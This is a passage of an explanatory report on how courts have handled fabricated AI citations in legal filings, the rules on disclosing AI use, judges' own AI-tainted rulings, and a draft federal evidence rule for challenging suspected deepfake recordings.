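Fabricated citations have probably become more likely to be caught and recorded. Opposing lawyers have learned that a court may make the other side pay for the time spent exposing a fake, as when an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500. Judges now suspect AI when they cannot find a case. Charlotin, who keeps a database of these cases, has built an automated checker, and other people send him decisions. The counts also depend on who collects them. In early June 2026 his database held 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

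The database's growth sped up in the autumn of 2025, from two or three decisions a day in September to five or six in December. It then held steady, at about 5.3 a day from late December to mid-May 2026 and 5.0 a day from then until October. More people were presumably using AI in 2026, so the steady pace could mean that fabrications were becoming rarer in AI-assisted filings. It could also mean that judges were writing about fewer of them, or that Charlotin, who runs the database, could not add cases any faster. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg Government that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

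### Which lawyers, and which tools

Most lawyers in these cases work alone or in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the 129 firms and public offices involved in the 114 American cases in the database, as of 9 October 2025, where lawyers or paralegals were responsible. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of up to 25 lawyers. The lawyers with the faulty filings represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

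Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, suggests that overworked lawyers with little support staff are the most tempted to misuse AI. That is plausible, but small practices also make up most of the American legal profession, so she would need to know their share of all filings to show that they misuse AI more often. Large firms may also catch more errors before anyone else sees them, but they don't catch them all. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, apologised to a court for AI errors in a filing.

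Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Others involved products sold specifically to lawyers, including tools from Westlaw and Lexis. These products search a collection of real decisions and give the model relevant passages to write from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes wholly invented cases less likely, but the model can still misread a decision or cite it for a point it does not support. *Hallucination Free?*, a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited by UNC Law Library, found that such tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of queries.

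If each query has a 17% chance of a faulty answer and the errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84% chance of getting at least one faulty answer (1 − 0.83¹⁰). The researchers tested products from 2024, and current ones may do much better. But even at 2% per query, the chance over ten questions is 18%. A lawyer whose tool has been right for months also has less reason to expect a mistake.

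Court records from 2026 show that specialist tools still make mistakes, though not how often. In April the Sixth Circuit denied payment for an appeal to a court-appointed lawyer who had drafted two briefs with Westlaw's CoCounsel, and sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar. Every case he cited existed, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated what two of the cases had decided.

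Invented quotations from real cases are harder to catch than the invented cases in Mata. Anyone can discover that Varghese does not exist by typing its citation into a free website, but checking a quotation requires opening the case and looking for the words. In a California appeal in 2025, 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were false, although most of the cases were real. The lawyer had written his own drafts and asked ChatGPT to improve them. An analysis published by Social Science Space found the proofreading program Grammarly among the tools in the database. AI tools can also invent the facts of a case. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A firm that responded to Mata only by confirming that each case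 exists would miss most of these errors.

### Why the penalties have not stopped it

The programmer Simon Willison thought in 2023 that the publicity around Mata would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive, after the database gained 20 cases in a single month. By then, OpenAI's launch-day warning and the courts' warnings were both public.

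In many of the cases Pfefferkorn studied, the lawyer had not understood that the tool could produce false results. A heavier fine does not deter a lawyer who is unaware of the risk, and she doubts that anything less than compulsory training and a signed declaration in every court will reach every lawyer. Courts have started to write such rules.

Other lawyers used AI despite knowing the risk. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about false AI output in June 2023, and its policy required written permission and full checks. The partner in Johnson v. Dunn knew there were limits on using AI and ignored them. In its response to the court, Butler Snow attributed this to the "convenience of artificial intelligence".

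For lawyers like these, the size and likelihood of the penalty ought to matter. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes three hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each, for a total of $900. Suppose also that an unchecked AI draft has a 30% chance of containing a fabrication, and that courts catch and fine one in five of those. With a $3,000 fine, the expected cost of not checking is 0.3 × 0.2 × $3,000 = $180. Checking would pay for itself only if the fine reached $15,000. The two fines are real amounts, but the other inputs are invented. Among American lawyers in the database whom a court ordered to pay, the median amount was $3,000, and the Sixth Circuit ordered each of its two lawyers to pay $15,000.

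The calculation leaves out lost clients and public embarrassment, which may hurt a lawyer much more than the fine. Manasco was not persuaded that these deter lawyers either. If they did, she wrote in a passage quoted by Legal AI Governance, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Removal from a case is harder to treat as a business expense because the lawyer loses the client. Her approach is therefore more likely than fines to change how lawyers behave, but many judges have not followed it. Of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer, only 158 record a payment and 116 a professional sanction.

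Judges have also tended to punish lying about fabricated citations more than failing to check them. Castel made this point in 2023. Three years later the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, mainly because they had not been candid about AI, and said that prompt disclosure might have earned a lighter penalty. Rewarding honesty saves courts time, and it would be strange to treat a lawyer who confesses like one who lies. But it also means that lawyers who apologise quickly face little penalty for the original carelessness. Manasco's order is an exception, since the three lawyers admitted what had happened within days and were still removed from the case.

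Collecting the money can be a problem too. In a New York case, a judge had to order a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who uncovered his false citations, after he gave them the "runaround", according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Some lawyers repeat the mistake after a court has caught them. Pfefferkorn found five who appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days. In May 2026 a Colorado federal judge fined a lawyer and his firm $5,000 for a miscited case, ten months after fining them $3,000 for a brief with nearly 30 defective citations. Five lawyers are too few to generalise from, but these cases show that a penalty does not always change a lawyer's behaviour.

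### People without lawyers

Most of the Americans in the database have no lawyer. They have no licence to suspend and no clients to lose, so they don't face the penalties that worry lawyers most. Rule 11 applies to them, but judges rarely order them to pay under it. An early 2026 version of Charlotin's database lists 24 American decisions about self-represented people dated 12 to 23 January, of which 15 ended in a warning and two in an order to pay. Of the 17 decisions about lawyers in the same period, four ended in a warning and one in an order to pay, so such orders were rare for both groups in those two weeks.

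A few people have received heavier penalties. On 14 June 2023, eight days before the order in Mata, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint over invented cases and awarded the other side its legal fees. In November 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota was more lenient with a man who admitted using an AI drafting tool and apologised. The judge dismissed his claim but declined to punish him under Rule 11.

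Leniency makes sense because these filers were less able than Schwartz to check their citations. He was a trained lawyer and knew of free websites where he could look up a citation. Someone fighting an eviction or a debt claim may not know such websites exist or be able to tell whether a real decision supports the argument. Pfefferkorn calls it a scandal that so many people who cannot afford a lawyer have been let down by the tools they turned to instead. Charlotin, who has read more of these decisions than almost anyone, still thinks AI has improved access to justice. The two views are compatible, since the database contains only the filings that went wrong. If judges fined self-represented people the way they fine lawyers, they might also deter people whom a chatbot had helped to make a sound argument.

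The opposing side still has to respond to every invented case, whoever filed it, and often cannot recover the cost. Warnings help only if the person warned has some way to act on them. In a November 2025 Indiana case, a man suing a lender relied on a case that did not exist. The court then let him file a "Case Law Verification Index" to show that his authorities were real, but according to Charlotin, the index contained more hallucinations.

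## Court rules for AI-assisted filings and judges' own use of AI

Judges can penalise a lawyer only after a fabricated citation has reached the court, so some have also tried to prevent fabrications by requiring filers to disclose AI use or certify that they checked its output. The best-known early order came six months after ChatGPT's release. Courts still disagree about whether such rules help. Courts were slower to write rules for their own judges and staff.

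### Orders, court-wide rules and existing duties

An American federal judge can issue a standing order, a set of instructions for every case assigned to that judge. In Texas, Judge Brantley Starr issued one about AI on 30 May 2023, three weeks before the penalties in Mata. It required everyone appearing before him to certify either that they would not draft any filing with generative AI, or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Judges can issue standing orders quickly because they need no committee or comment period, but each order covers only that judge's cases.

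Some later orders required much more. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by an advisory body for the civil courts of England and Wales, quotes one that a Pennsylvania magistrate judge issued in May 2025. That order requires filers to disclose any use of generative AI, name the tool, explain how they used it, identify exactly which passages it produced, and certify that they checked every citation.

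Since September 2024, a court-wide rule in the Northern District of Texas, where Starr sits, has required any brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page. The filer has to identify the AI-written parts only if the judge asks. Unlike Starr's certificate, which was a promise to check the AI's work, the disclosure doesn't show whether anyone checked it.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate much like Starr's in November 2023. Most of the lawyers who commented opposed it, mainly because existing rules already held them responsible for false citations. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024. It reminded lawyers that they must check that their filings are truthful and accurate, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse a violation. A Dallas lawyer may therefore have to disclose AI use in a trial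 brief but not in the appeal.

The American Bar Association, a voluntary body whose model conduct rules most states follow in some form, also relied on existing duties. Its Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, explains how they apply to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect clients' confidential information and supervise staff who use the tool. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. That flexibility is sensible but offers little protection to a lawyer who wrongly believes that a tool is reliable. The opinion is advice, and each state enforces its own conduct rules.

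### Florida, New South Wales and England

Several of Florida's local court circuits had set their own rules requiring filers to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. On 28 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, called the result a "patchwork" and barred lower courts from imposing such requirements. It instead amended a statewide rule so that anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges may reprimand violators, strike the document, dismiss the case or order payment of the other side's fees.

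The new rule took effect on 15 June 2026, 18 days after the court announced it and three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The court took public comments afterwards, until 11 August. The change was far quicker than the usual three-year federal process.

The Florida rule is stricter than it looks. Signers already had to represent that there were good grounds for a document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise about authorities has no such qualification, so a lawyer who checked carefully and still missed a fake has arguably broken it, although the judge decides whether to impose a penalty. The rule applies however the filer wrote the document, so it will not go out of date when the tools change. But it covers only legal authorities, so invented police testimony, like that in the New Mexico murder appeal, would fall under the older and vaguer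 duty to have good grounds.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has had a more restrictive practice note in force since February 2025. An affidavit or witness statement must state that AI did not generate its content. Lawyers may use AI in written submissions, but must confirm in the text that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. In exceptional cases, they can ask the court for permission to use AI for an exhibit to a witness statement.

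England has moved more slowly. The Civil Justice Council agreed to study the question in January 2025, according to its page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, and published its interim report in February 2026. Its final report followed at the end of October with 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026). The Civil Procedure Rule Committee still has to write the practice direction that the report proposes. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that a judge had already given experts an instruction in line with the recommendations.

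The council decided against a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in legal arguments, as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for the document. It proposed stricter rules for witnesses. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that witnesses of fact would declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, so that the evidence stays in their own words. Experts whose reports AI had shaped would have to give enough detail for the other side to test those reports.

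The working group's remit did not cover people without lawyers. Its interim report noted that a declaration might alert the judge to unreliable material, but that filers might ignore the requirement. The working group also did not want to discourage tools that help people who cannot afford advice. Its final report recommended urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers. In the United States, they account for most of the recorded cases of fabricated material, so the English proposals as they stand may not reach the people most likely to file an invented case.

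### What disclosure and verification catch

The table shows what a lawyer would have to do with the same AI-assisted brief in different courts.

| Court | Duty |
|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | Disclose AI use on the first page |
| The Pennsylvania magistrate judge | Name the tool, identify its text and certify every citation |
| Fifth Circuit | No special duty; check accuracy as always |
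| Florida state courts | Vouch that authorities exist and are accurately cited, with or without AI |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | Confirm in the text that authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant |
| England and Wales (proposed) | Name the responsible lawyer; no declaration about AI |

Disclosing AI use gives the judge a reason to check a brief more closely, but it is a weak signal of fabrication. Suppose lawyers used AI for 600 of 1,000 briefs, and 30 of those 600 contain a fabricated citation. Even if every lawyer discloses honestly, the judge still has to search 600 briefs to find the 30. Once lawyers use AI for every brief, disclosure does not narrow the search. The lawyers most likely to file fabricated citations may also be the least likely to read the disclosure rule.

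Disclosure rules also have to define AI use. The Civil Justice Council's working group agreed to leave out spell checkers and transcription, but its members disagreed about legal research software that uses AI. The council worried that AI would soon be so common in legal tools that lawyers could hardly tell when they had used it. It also expected declarations to raise more questions for judges and add to delays. A detailed disclosure like Pennsylvania's can also reveal a lawyer's case preparation, which American courts usually protect from the other side.

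A duty to verify addresses errors whatever their source. It adds almost no work for careful lawyers, who already had to check, but a person can sign a promise to verify as carelessly as a brief, much as the Indiana litigant did with his verification index. Still, lawyers who do not know that chatbots make up cases may learn it from a promise that mentions invented authorities, and anyone who has signed one would find it hard to plead ignorance later.

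Disclosing AI use is more useful for witness statements than for legal arguments, where it may do little. Anyone can look up a cited case in a database, but a judge may never find out that a chatbot reworded a witness's memory of a car crash unless the witness or the solicitor says so. England and New South Wales therefore have good reason to ask for a declaration about AI use in witness statements.

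Counts of fabricated citations cannot show which approach works better, partly because a court that requires certificates may look harder for violations and find more, making its rule seem ineffective.

The variety of rules is probably a nuisance for a national law firm, which can pay someone to track them. It is harder on a solo lawyer, or on a tenant without a lawyer who has to find one judge's order on a court website. Florida's court argued for uniformity because the local rules differed, and did not cite anyone who had broken one out of confusion. It did learn from the local orders, which had contained penalties, and it wrote penalties into the statewide rule so that nobody would doubt judges' power to impose them. OpenAI's argument predicts this sort of learning, though it took until 2026.

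### Two rulings with invented content

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out serious errors. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. A temporary restraining order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi referred to allegations, parties and declarations that did not exist, according to ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* Wingate at first blamed "clerical errors" and refused to explain further.

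Both judges explained in October what had happened, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* quotes their letters. In Neals's chambers, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research. Neals banned generative AI for research and drafting, and so did the intern's law school. In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Drafts there normally went through several reviews, including checks with citation software, but this one entered the public record before anyone had done those reviews.

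Neals relied on a ban and Wingate on a review, and neither safeguard worked. A ban does not help a judge notice that an intern has broken it. A review can catch an invented quotation whoever wrote it, but only if every ruling must be reviewed before publication. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) notes that neither draft had gone through the usual review. Both chambers would probably have caught the errors, even without a ban, if they had made it impossible to publish a ruling before someone had confirmed its citations.

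By then judges had been punishing lawyers for the same mistake for two years, yet it still appeared in their own rulings. Judges' errors can also do more harm than lawyers' errors, because a ruling binds the parties and other courts may follow it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Grassley that it did not systematically track such incidents. The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check any ruling against them for hallucinations, which costs less than an appeal, but a litigant without a lawyer may not be able to do this.

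### Guidance for judges and their staff

A federal task force formed in early 2025 had already been working on rules for judges. It sent interim guidance to courts nationwide on 31 July, according to FedScoop, 11 days after Wingate's order and 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The judiciary did not publish the guidance, but described it in a letter to Grassley. The guidance allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, but warns them against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and recommends "extreme caution" when they use AI on novel legal questions. Users should verify all AI output and remain accountable for it. The guidance is voluntary, according to MeriTalk.

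In its letter, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts called the guidance "temporary guideposts" for use until the judiciary developed a permanent policy. No permanent policy had replaced it by September 2026. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Reuters report, the appeals judge who leads the 24-member task force expected further work over the following year. The group had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

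State courts' rules also vary. New York's court system released an interim policy for all its judges and staff in October 2025, after 18 months of work, according to Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct*. California's model policy, summarised in the California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025), makes users responsible for correcting AI errors and requires a label or watermark on public material if AI generated a substantial part of it. In England, the judiciary issued a position statement in October 2026 that allows AI to support court work but not to replace judges' decisions, Scottish Legal News reported.

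### How many federal judges use AI

The best figures on federal judges' use of AI come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool on the survey's list in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

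If the judges who replied were typical, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. But judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, or judges who used it may have been more reluctant to say so. The 69 who reported using AI are only 14% of everyone the researchers contacted, so the share among all federal judges could be much lower than among those who replied.

The answers also depend on what judges count as AI. On a later question, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, but 15 of those judges had already reported using one of the listed tools. Many of the listed tools are AI features in legal research services that judges have used for years. Westlaw's was the most common, used by 38.4% of judges, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. The Civil Justice Council is worried about the same difficulty of deciding what counts as AI in lawyers' declarations. Few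 judges reported the riskiest uses, with 1.8% using AI to draft documents filed in cases and 1.8% using it to make decisions.

A third of the judges permitted their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy, more than four months after the interim guidance. Some judges who prohibited AI still let their clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, while some who permitted it banned it for drafting. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026), an account of a three-judge panel at a software company's conference, argues that practical limits work better than blanket bans. The company sells AI tools to lawyers, but the failure in Neals's chambers also supports this view.

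Practical limits on AI use depend on judges and clerks knowing what can go wrong, but 61% of the judges said either that court administrators had not offered them AI training or that they were not sure whether it had been offered. Only 16.7% of district judges had attended any. The National Center for State Courts knew of no state that required AI training for its judges, Law360 reported in June 2026. One federal judge in the survey described a less harmful encounter with AI errors than Wingate's. A law clerk who had finished a memo without AI asked an AI tool, out of curiosity, to write one on the same question. The AI-written memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake.

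## Deepfakes and proof that a recording is genuine

A doubtful recording is harder for a judge to check than a doubtful case citation, because there is no database of real conversations to search. American federal courts still admit recordings under a rule that dates from 1975, when convincing fakes were difficult to make. A committee has been working on a rule for deepfakes since 2023 but has not formally proposed one.

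### How a recording becomes evidence

Before a jury can hear a recording, the party offering it, called the proponent, has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for this. The proponent needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine, and the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could think so. A judge who suspects a fake may therefore have to admit the recording and leave the question to the jury.

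Suppose a tenant sues her landlord and offers a voicemail in which he seems to threaten to change the locks. The landlord says someone cloned his voice. Under Rule 901(a), the tenant can normally get the voicemail admitted by testifying that she has spoken to him for years and recognises his voice. The landlord can still tell the jury that the message is fake.

In 2026, a federal court in Virginia handled a similar dispute in Burnley v. Valentin, a case about a settlement agreement. The defendant said a recording of a phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and found the recording authenticated because a witness knew the defendant's voice, according to the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

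A good voice clone can fool a witness who knows the speaker. Suppose that people who know the landlord would recognise his voice in 95% of genuine messages and 80% of good clones. The tenant's testimony is then almost as likely if the voicemail is a good clone as if it is real, so it is only weak evidence that the voicemail is real.

### The draft rule

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has a working draft, Rule 901(c), that would make the judge decide disputes over whether a recording is genuine before the jury hears it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the draft's text and the committee's reasons for not proposing it yet. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee.

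Under the draft, a party who claims that an item was fabricated with generative AI would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The judge could then admit the item only if the proponent showed that it was more likely than not authentic. The judge would weigh the evidence and decide this, rather than asking only whether a reasonable jury could find the item authentic. The challenger would also normally have to give notice before trial.

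In the voicemail case, the judge would still apply the ordinary test if the landlord only claimed that "it's AI." To change that, the landlord would need evidence, such as phone records showing that he didn't call the tenant that day, or testimony from an expert who had found signs that the audio was synthetic.

It is not clear how much more a challenger would have to show. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, Furman suggested that a challenger might need only a sworn statement that he was not the person in the recording. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, replied that a judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. If judges readily accepted such statements, anyone willing to swear to a denial could trigger the harder test.

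Once the landlord had made his showing, the tenant would have to convince the judge that the voicemail was probably real. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness's recognition of the voice will not ordinarily be enough at this stage. The tenant would do better to produce the phone itself, with the message stored where the phone normally keeps voicemails, and the phone company's record of a call at the right time and of the right length. If she had only an audio file she had emailed to herself before replacing her phone, the judge might exclude a genuine recording of a threat.

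The committee accepts that risk because it expects judges, who would see many of these disputes, to become better at resolving them than jurors who see one. Even if the judge admitted the voicemail, the landlord could still present evidence to the jury that it was fake.

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, asked how a challenger could make the required showing if nobody can detect a good deepfake. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but pointed to indirect signs, such as which device a file came from and whether it is stored among genuine files. The draft would therefore work best for people who can get the original device or reconstruct the file's history.

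### What courts do without a rule

Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a California housing dispute, is one of the first known American cases in which a judge caught a party offering a deepfake as evidence. The plaintiffs submitted videos of a supposed witness whose voice was monotone and whose mouth did not match her words. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a video she accepted as genuine and concluded that they did not show the same person. One file's metadata also listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, although the plaintiffs' account required features that only an iPhone 15 or later had.

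Kolakowski dismissed the whole case in 2025 as a punishment. She remained suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them. Capra commented in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book that the fake looked like "one of the worst deepfakes ever". The case shows that an attentive judge can catch a crude fake, but gives little reason to expect a judge to catch a good one.

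Other courts have had to decide what to do when a party merely claims that a recording is fake, and their answers differ. In February 2026 New York's highest court ruled, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority gave little weight to the fact that the videos showed furniture that was really in the home, because people who make deepfakes often start with real footage. It was also concerned that a person who had held the videos had technical skills.

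The dissenting judges objected that a litigant in New York could now demand proof that a video was genuine without offering any reason to doubt it. One of them, Judge Singas, compared the ruling unfavourably with the committee's draft, under which speculation about someone's technical skills would probably not have been enough to require that proof. If the videos were real, the decision kept evidence of abuse out of the case.

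An Iowa appeals court took nearly the opposite view. A defendant in a sexual abuse case argued, without evidence, that a video of the crime might be a deepfake, and the court upheld the trial judge's decision to admit it. Maryland's highest court had held in 2024 that the party offering a recording need not rule out every possibility that it is fake. These courts reached the result the draft would require without it, which supports the view that existing law can cope. But Capra points out that the Iowa defendant had no evidence of fabrication. If he had produced some, the prosecution would still have had to meet only the old, low standard.

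Even a weak claim that a recording is fake can take time and money to answer. In a Nevada lawsuit over a confrontation with casino security, the plaintiff said a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage showed that someone had inserted words he never said. The police supplied a sworn declaration, the casino's side paid for a forensic report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

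In 2025 Louisiana passed a law requiring lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer can ask a client for the original phone but may be no better than a judge at recognising a cloned voice, and the duty does not cover people who represent themselves. The same year, the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute published a short guide for judges. The guide suggests that judges ask where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else supports it. Judges could use these questions without waiting for a new rule.

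Rules that rely on someone to challenge a recording are harder to use when only one side is in court. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice with cheap software, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse in the country. A judge would sign the restraining order "every single time", he said. Courts often grant such orders at first without hearing from the other person, so nobody is there to challenge the recording. A rule like 901(c) would not help until that person could respond.

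### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also help people dismiss real recordings as fake, because everyone knows that fakes exist. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. In the voicemail example, the landlord might have made the threat and then blamed AI.

The draft's requirement of evidence would stop him from using a bare claim to make the tenant provide extra proof, but it would do less to stop him from raising general doubt among the jurors. For that, the committee relies on judges' existing powers. Judges can exclude evidence that would distract or confuse a jury. One trial judge excluded a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, and a federal appeals court approved that decision in 2019. Judges can also stop lawyers from making arguments that have no basis in the evidence. A federal judge in New York overturned a judgment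 because a lawyer had told jurors, without any support, that the other side's videos were "manufactured".

Judges do not always use these powers. The Iowa defendant could still tell the jury that the video was a deepfake. In a California wiretap case, a federal judge refused the defendant's request to inspect the recording equipment but allowed him to argue to the jury that the recordings were fabricated.

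Edward Cheng, a law professor, argues that no special rule is needed because people will adjust. He expects that as fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely more on the witnesses who vouch for them, much as they do with other evidence. Capra replies that this adjustment could take a long time, during which fakes would deceive some juries. He also objects that jurors who distrust recordings in general would doubt a real video as much as a fake one.

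Like OpenAI's case for early release, Cheng's argument relies on people learning from experience. A juror who has made a fake video on a phone is less likely to believe every video. But unless jurors can also tell real recordings from fake ones, that experience may only make them doubt both, which makes it harder for the victim of a real threat to prove it. Awareness alone, the weak form of OpenAI's claim, can therefore make a court less likely to reach the right result.

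### Detection and provenance labels

The committee's draft assumes that software will not solve the problem. Capra told the May meeting that even the companies that develop AI tools had not found a reliable way to detect what those tools produce. Detection programs can do well on test collections, but they are less accurate on files that have been compressed and reposted or made with newer methods. Many give only a probability, such as 86% likely to be fake, and do not account for compression or lighting that might explain the result.

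Some developers mark their output to make it easier to recognise. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, puts a moving logo on its videos, but other companies soon offered free tools that remove it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, used one of these tools on 20 Sora videos and asked three chatbots to examine the results. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also makes, failed to identify them as AI-generated 92.5% of the time.

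A provenance label instead certifies where a genuine file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for such labels called Content Credentials. A camera that uses the standard attaches a digitally signed record of the device and the time of capture, and compatible editing software adds later changes to the record. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. Provenance labels are the more promising approach for courts because honest people have a reason to keep a credential, while people who make fakes have every reason to remove a watermark.

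Provenance labels will not help with most evidence for some time. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined C2PA or related efforts, but Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner quoted in the agenda book, says that the vast majority of photographs submitted as evidence carry no provenance data, so a missing label does not show that a photograph is fake. A label can also mislead, because it certifies that a camera took the picture, not that the scene was real. If someone photographs an AI image on a screen, the camera will record the result as a new photograph.

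Daniel prefers to examine the phone or computer that an item came from. A photograph normally sits among others with consistent dates and file names, and the operating system logs when it arrived and which program created it. If a threatening message exists only as a screenshot, with no matching entry in the phone's message database or backups, someone probably faked it. This method works on existing devices and does not depend on any one AI model's mistakes, but a tenant without a lawyer may not be able to pay an examiner. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, warns that when a file alone cannot prove that it is genuine, "whoever holds its history wins". In a dispute with a large company, the company will often hold that history.

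### What a survey of judges could count

The committee has hesitated mainly because it has seen few cases. It asked the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, to survey trial judges in January 2026. Of the 931 judges who responded (45%), only 15 said that a litigant in one of their cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake.

Ten of the 15 judges had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. If the judges who did not reply had similar experience, the national total would be between 53 and 62, very few for the whole federal court system. The true figure could be lower, since judges who had seen a challenge may have been more likely to reply.

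The researchers could trace only four of the reported cases, and some of those were not really about deepfakes. In one, from 2022, the parties had argued about a zoomed-in clip of a genuine video. In another, the challenger's expert report arrived too late for the court to consider. The court's records of a third contain no sign of a dispute.

The fourth shows what the survey could not count. An informant in Texas gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the federal indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped that case without explaining why, and its public record contains no ruling on whether the evidence was genuine. The fabrication came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa notes that nobody has established that generative AI produced the material. The rule-makers learned of the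 fabrication because one judge mentioned it in a questionnaire.

The survey covered only challenges, so it would have missed any fake that everyone believed. It also did not cover state courts, which hear most disputes about families and housing. Furman told the committee that deepfakes might appear there first. Erica Yew, a California state judge, knows of no central place where courts can report deepfakes and thinks they are more common than the public record suggests.

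The judges' opinions also give no clear direction. Of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55% wanted new rules of evidence for such challenges, compared with only five of the 15 who had. Fifteen judges are too few to settle the matter. Of the judges without experience, 82% said they would require the challenger to make some initial showing, as the draft does. Of the 17 who reported what they had done in practice, including two who had not said whether they had faced a challenge, eight had required such a showing and nine had not.

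### Whether to wait for cases

UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes the committee's 2025 decision not to publish the draft for comment, but to keep it ready for quick use if problems arose. In May 2026 the committee held the draft back again, citing the lack of cases.

Members who wanted to wait argued that forgery is an old problem. Judges have long dealt with disputed signatures and edited photographs, and anyone who knowingly offers fake evidence commits a crime. Shapiro warned that a special rule might encourage parties to claim that evidence is a deepfake, delaying trials and forcing the government to hire experts routinely. The technology could also change so much in two years that a rule written now would fit badly. Some members also saw no reason for the draft's definition to cover fakes made with generative AI but not those made in other ways.

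The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft rule, as did a member who thought fabricated content would inevitably reach the courts. Capra argued that the low standard in Rule 901(a) would let many good fakes through. He added that, because federal amendments take so long, the committee could publish the draft, watch the courts for the following year, and withdraw it if nothing happened. Another member objected that people expect the committee to publish a rule only when it is ready to propose it.

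Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who had proposed that judges rather than juries should decide whether evidence is authentic, criticised an earlier decision to wait on a deepfake rule. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she said the delay would leave judges without new tools for at least three to five years.

Keeping a draft rule in reserve saves the time needed to write it, but more than two years of comment and review remain. Furman told the committee that even if it published the rule in the summer of 2026, the rule could not take effect until 1 December 2028. The committee's decision to wait added another year, so the normal process would now end in December 2029 at the earliest, six years after work on the problem began.

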